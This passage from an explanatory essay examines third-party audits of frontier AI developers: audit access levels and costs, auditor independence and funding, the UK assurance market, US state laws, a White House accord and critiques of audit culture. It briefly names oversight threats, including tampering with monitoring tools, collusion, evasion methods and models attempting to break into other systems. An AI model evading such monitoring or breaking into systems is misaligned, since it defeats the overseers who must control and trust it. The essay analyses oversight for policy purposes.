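| 2 | Some internals, safety cases, staff interviews; months | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
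| 3 | All models and records; years | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion |
| 4 | Hardware checks and surprise inspections as well; continuous | The company is complying, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They want level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

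The scheme covers whole companies because a finding about one product may not hold for the company that makes it. A company's public chatbot may be well protected while its staff use a more powerful internal model with fewer safeguards. The company may also relax a filter soon after the tests, or secure its website but leave the stored model weights exposed. An accurate finding about the chatbot could therefore mislead customers who take it as a finding about the company.

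Practice was far from this at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that developers had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used private information. Some developers did not name the evaluators they used.

The proposal deserves some caution because several of its authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems. It counts a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a testing organisation, among the first level 1 audits, and three of the proposal's authors work at METR. They may well be right, but they are not neutral judges of whether the review qualifies as an audit. The scheme is also mostly technical. Auditors would check compliance with regulations too, but the proposal leaves out slow social effects that an ethics panel might put first,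 such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

### Who pays the assessor

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, distinguish three types of assurance. In first-party assurance, a company assesses itself. Second-party assessors are outsiders under contract to the company, and third-party assessors are outsiders with no such contract. Many people who say "third-party audit" mean a second-party one. Groves and colleagues admit that the line between second-party and third-party assurance is often unclear.

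The contract matters because the company can hire a different auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues blame accounting failures such as those at Enron and Wirecard on auditors who depended on a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI have even fewer potential clients. An auditor that earned all its income in equal fees from six developers would lose a sixth of it if it offended one of them and lost the contract.

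They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the company being audited would have to pay. One option would be to fund audits through a levy on all developers and have a public body choose the auditor. But an auditor with guaranteed fees can still depend on the company for access. Government institutes that test models before release don't rely on developers for funding, but they still need developers' cooperation when testing is voluntary.

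An assessor can also lose independence by helping the project it assesses. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) calls audits punitive and prefers "assurance", in which outsiders work with a project throughout its life and help to reduce its risks. A team with a faulty product would probably learn more from this than from an audit. But if the same outsiders later judge the improved product, they will be reviewing their own work, which the accountants' ethics code warns against. The simplest solution is to use separate firms for advising the team and reporting on the product.

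### A young profession

The UK had more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). They contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added, roughly the value of their output minus what they bought from other firms. The government thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI disappeared. That would require growth of about 30 per cent a year.

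These figures don't show whether the assurance the industry sells is reliable. In the foreword, the minister concedes that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap names four barriers: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about the systems, and too little innovation in methods. The barriers are connected. Assessors who can't see inside systems have little chance to learn how to examine them, and buyers will tend to choose the cheapest offer if they can't judge quality.

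*Going pro?* is a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group. It draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. The first two match technical and legal assurance, but the third is not ethics, and a person could have all three without ever having talked to someone affected by an AI system, such as a rejected job applicant.

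Interviewees disagreed about how much of each skill an assessor needs and who should certify it. Some wanted technical standards to clarify what an assessor has to do, while others said standards often restrict the work in practice. The same rules can do both. New York's bias audit, for example, is clearly defined but leaves out age. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for separate specialisms, which is sensible because few people could competently test a model, interpret a statute and interview patients. The fifteen interviewees can't represent a whole industry, and those who sell assurance stand to gain from rules that require it.

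Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, offer something closer to a working method. An assessor using it:

- lists who is responsible for what at each stage of a project;
- interviews those people with prepared questions;
- scores the project against descriptions of good and bad practice;
- writes a report with recommendations, on a template borrowed from accounting.

The method involves users and affected communities as well as engineers. The researchers tried it on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed experts about it. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

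The method has been tested, which puts it ahead of most similar tools. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work which found that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. But the method's designers also ran both trials. They acknowledge that experts working without it might find similar issues, and argue that its main advantage is consistency. Two teams could check this fairly easily by assessing the same housing tool separately and comparing their scores.

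### What the American measures buy

In 2026 several American lawmakers and companies decided that frontier models need outside auditors. Their measures buy quite different things.

| Measure | What it provides | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of frontier developers | Legal, with technical evidence |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for auditors, and a compulsory register | None directly; they regulate those who give it |
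| Virginia HB 797 | Recommendations for licensing auditors | None yet |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor for each of six companies | Technical |
| Accountants' certification | A review of a company's controls and tests of its AI agents | Technical, aimed at business risk |

The descriptions of the state laws come from the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and gave input on the Illinois bill, so it is a sympathetic source. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law. But the law requires each developer to write and follow its own framework for catastrophic risks, so a developer that sets itself a low standard and meets it may pass.

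California's AB 1405 bans anyone not on the state register from offering or conducting AI audits. This will stop some obvious frauds. Registration will demonstrate an auditor's competence only if the state also tests it, which is partly up to the working groups that SB 813 sets up to write standards.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems, an internal team checks this monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors oversees them all.

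The agreement had no dates until December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the main ones. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

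The companies may hire their auditors a month before they have the standards they will be audited against. This need not do any harm, since a firm can sign a contract in December and start work in February, but it becomes a problem if the auditor helps to write the standards in January. The auditor's task is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether controls work, while the December statement says the auditor will "monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous work and would need much deeper access. *Going pro?* would class these auditors as second-party assessors because the companies hire them.

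Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and strict qualifications for auditors would probably help it against newer competitors. The objection is still fair, because under the accord a two-week test by former colleagues and a year's work by strangers could both count as an independent assessment.

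Accountants have entered the market for assurance on AI agents. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification in October. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. Desai explains that the certification combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, with AIUC's own certificate for AI agents, which includes new tests every quarter.

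Quarterly tests suit products that change as often as AI agents do. But "business risk" mostly means risk to the firms that sell or use the agent. An agent that politely gives a bank's customers bad advice may be a much greater risk to them than to the bank. AIUC has separately told financial regulators that institutions should consider outside assessment where, among other things, a system has substantial autonomy or affects critical operations, customers or markets. This advice is reasonable, but it also covers many of AIUC's potential clients.

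None of the five measures provides ethical assurance. An auditor working under any of them could truthfully report full compliance without asking whether the company should have built the system.

### Comfort

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, is the best-known warning about this kind of growth. Power watched auditing spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities, and argued that it mainly produced comfort. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling the work. The organisation then improves its paperwork, sometimes at the expense of the work. When something goes wrong, people tend to demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing does any good.

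Much of Power's argument fits the White House Accord, in which only the first of the four layers has to involve examining a model. The other three can consist of people checking that other people have checked. The argument fits less well if the outside auditor tries to break through the controls, because a successful attack is evidence about the system rather than the paperwork. Power's argument is therefore strongest against audits with little access.

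Critics add that paid auditors can make a bad system look legitimate. A badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. For instance, if an AI agent seriously harms a customer, its maker could show the court a favourable audit as evidence of reasonable care, leaving the customer worse off than if nobody had audited the agent.

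An audit's result depends on more than who pays for it, however. Several platforms received negative opinions from audits they paid for under the Digital Services Act, and they could not keep the reports secret. One auditor of New York hiring tools seems never to have published a failure, but employers there can often avoid publishing a bad result.

This is the best argument for compulsory public reporting. A company may have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, and Brundage and colleagues would let it publish a shortened report while its board gets the full one. The public version should still name the auditor and whoever paid for the audit, list what the auditor saw and could not see, and describe the faults found. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had and what methods it used.

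Accreditation would address auditors' competence. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They admit that financial auditors still have conflicts of interest and focus too much on procedure. An accreditor for AI would also have to recognise good work, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* observes that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they should.

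The accreditor could avoid some of that difficulty by testing the auditors. It could give each applicant a system with known faults, such as an X-ray program that relies on chest drains, and count how many of the faults the applicant finds. It could test legal assessors by leaving a required document out of a file. Ethical judgements can't be marked against a list of correct answers, but the accreditor could still check whether a panel notices that a receptionist has never heard of the patients' right to opt out.

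Liability gives auditors a reason to stay careful after they are accredited. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result, to show how much an auditor has to lose. But Enron's investors still lost their money, and a small AI auditor may have too little to lose for liability to deter it. The average company in the UK's assurance market added about £1.9 million of value in 2024, so a £50 million judgment against one would probably bankrupt it and leave most of the victims unpaid. Compulsory insurance would help pay the victims and give insurers a financial reason to check how carefully an auditor works before anyone gets hurt.
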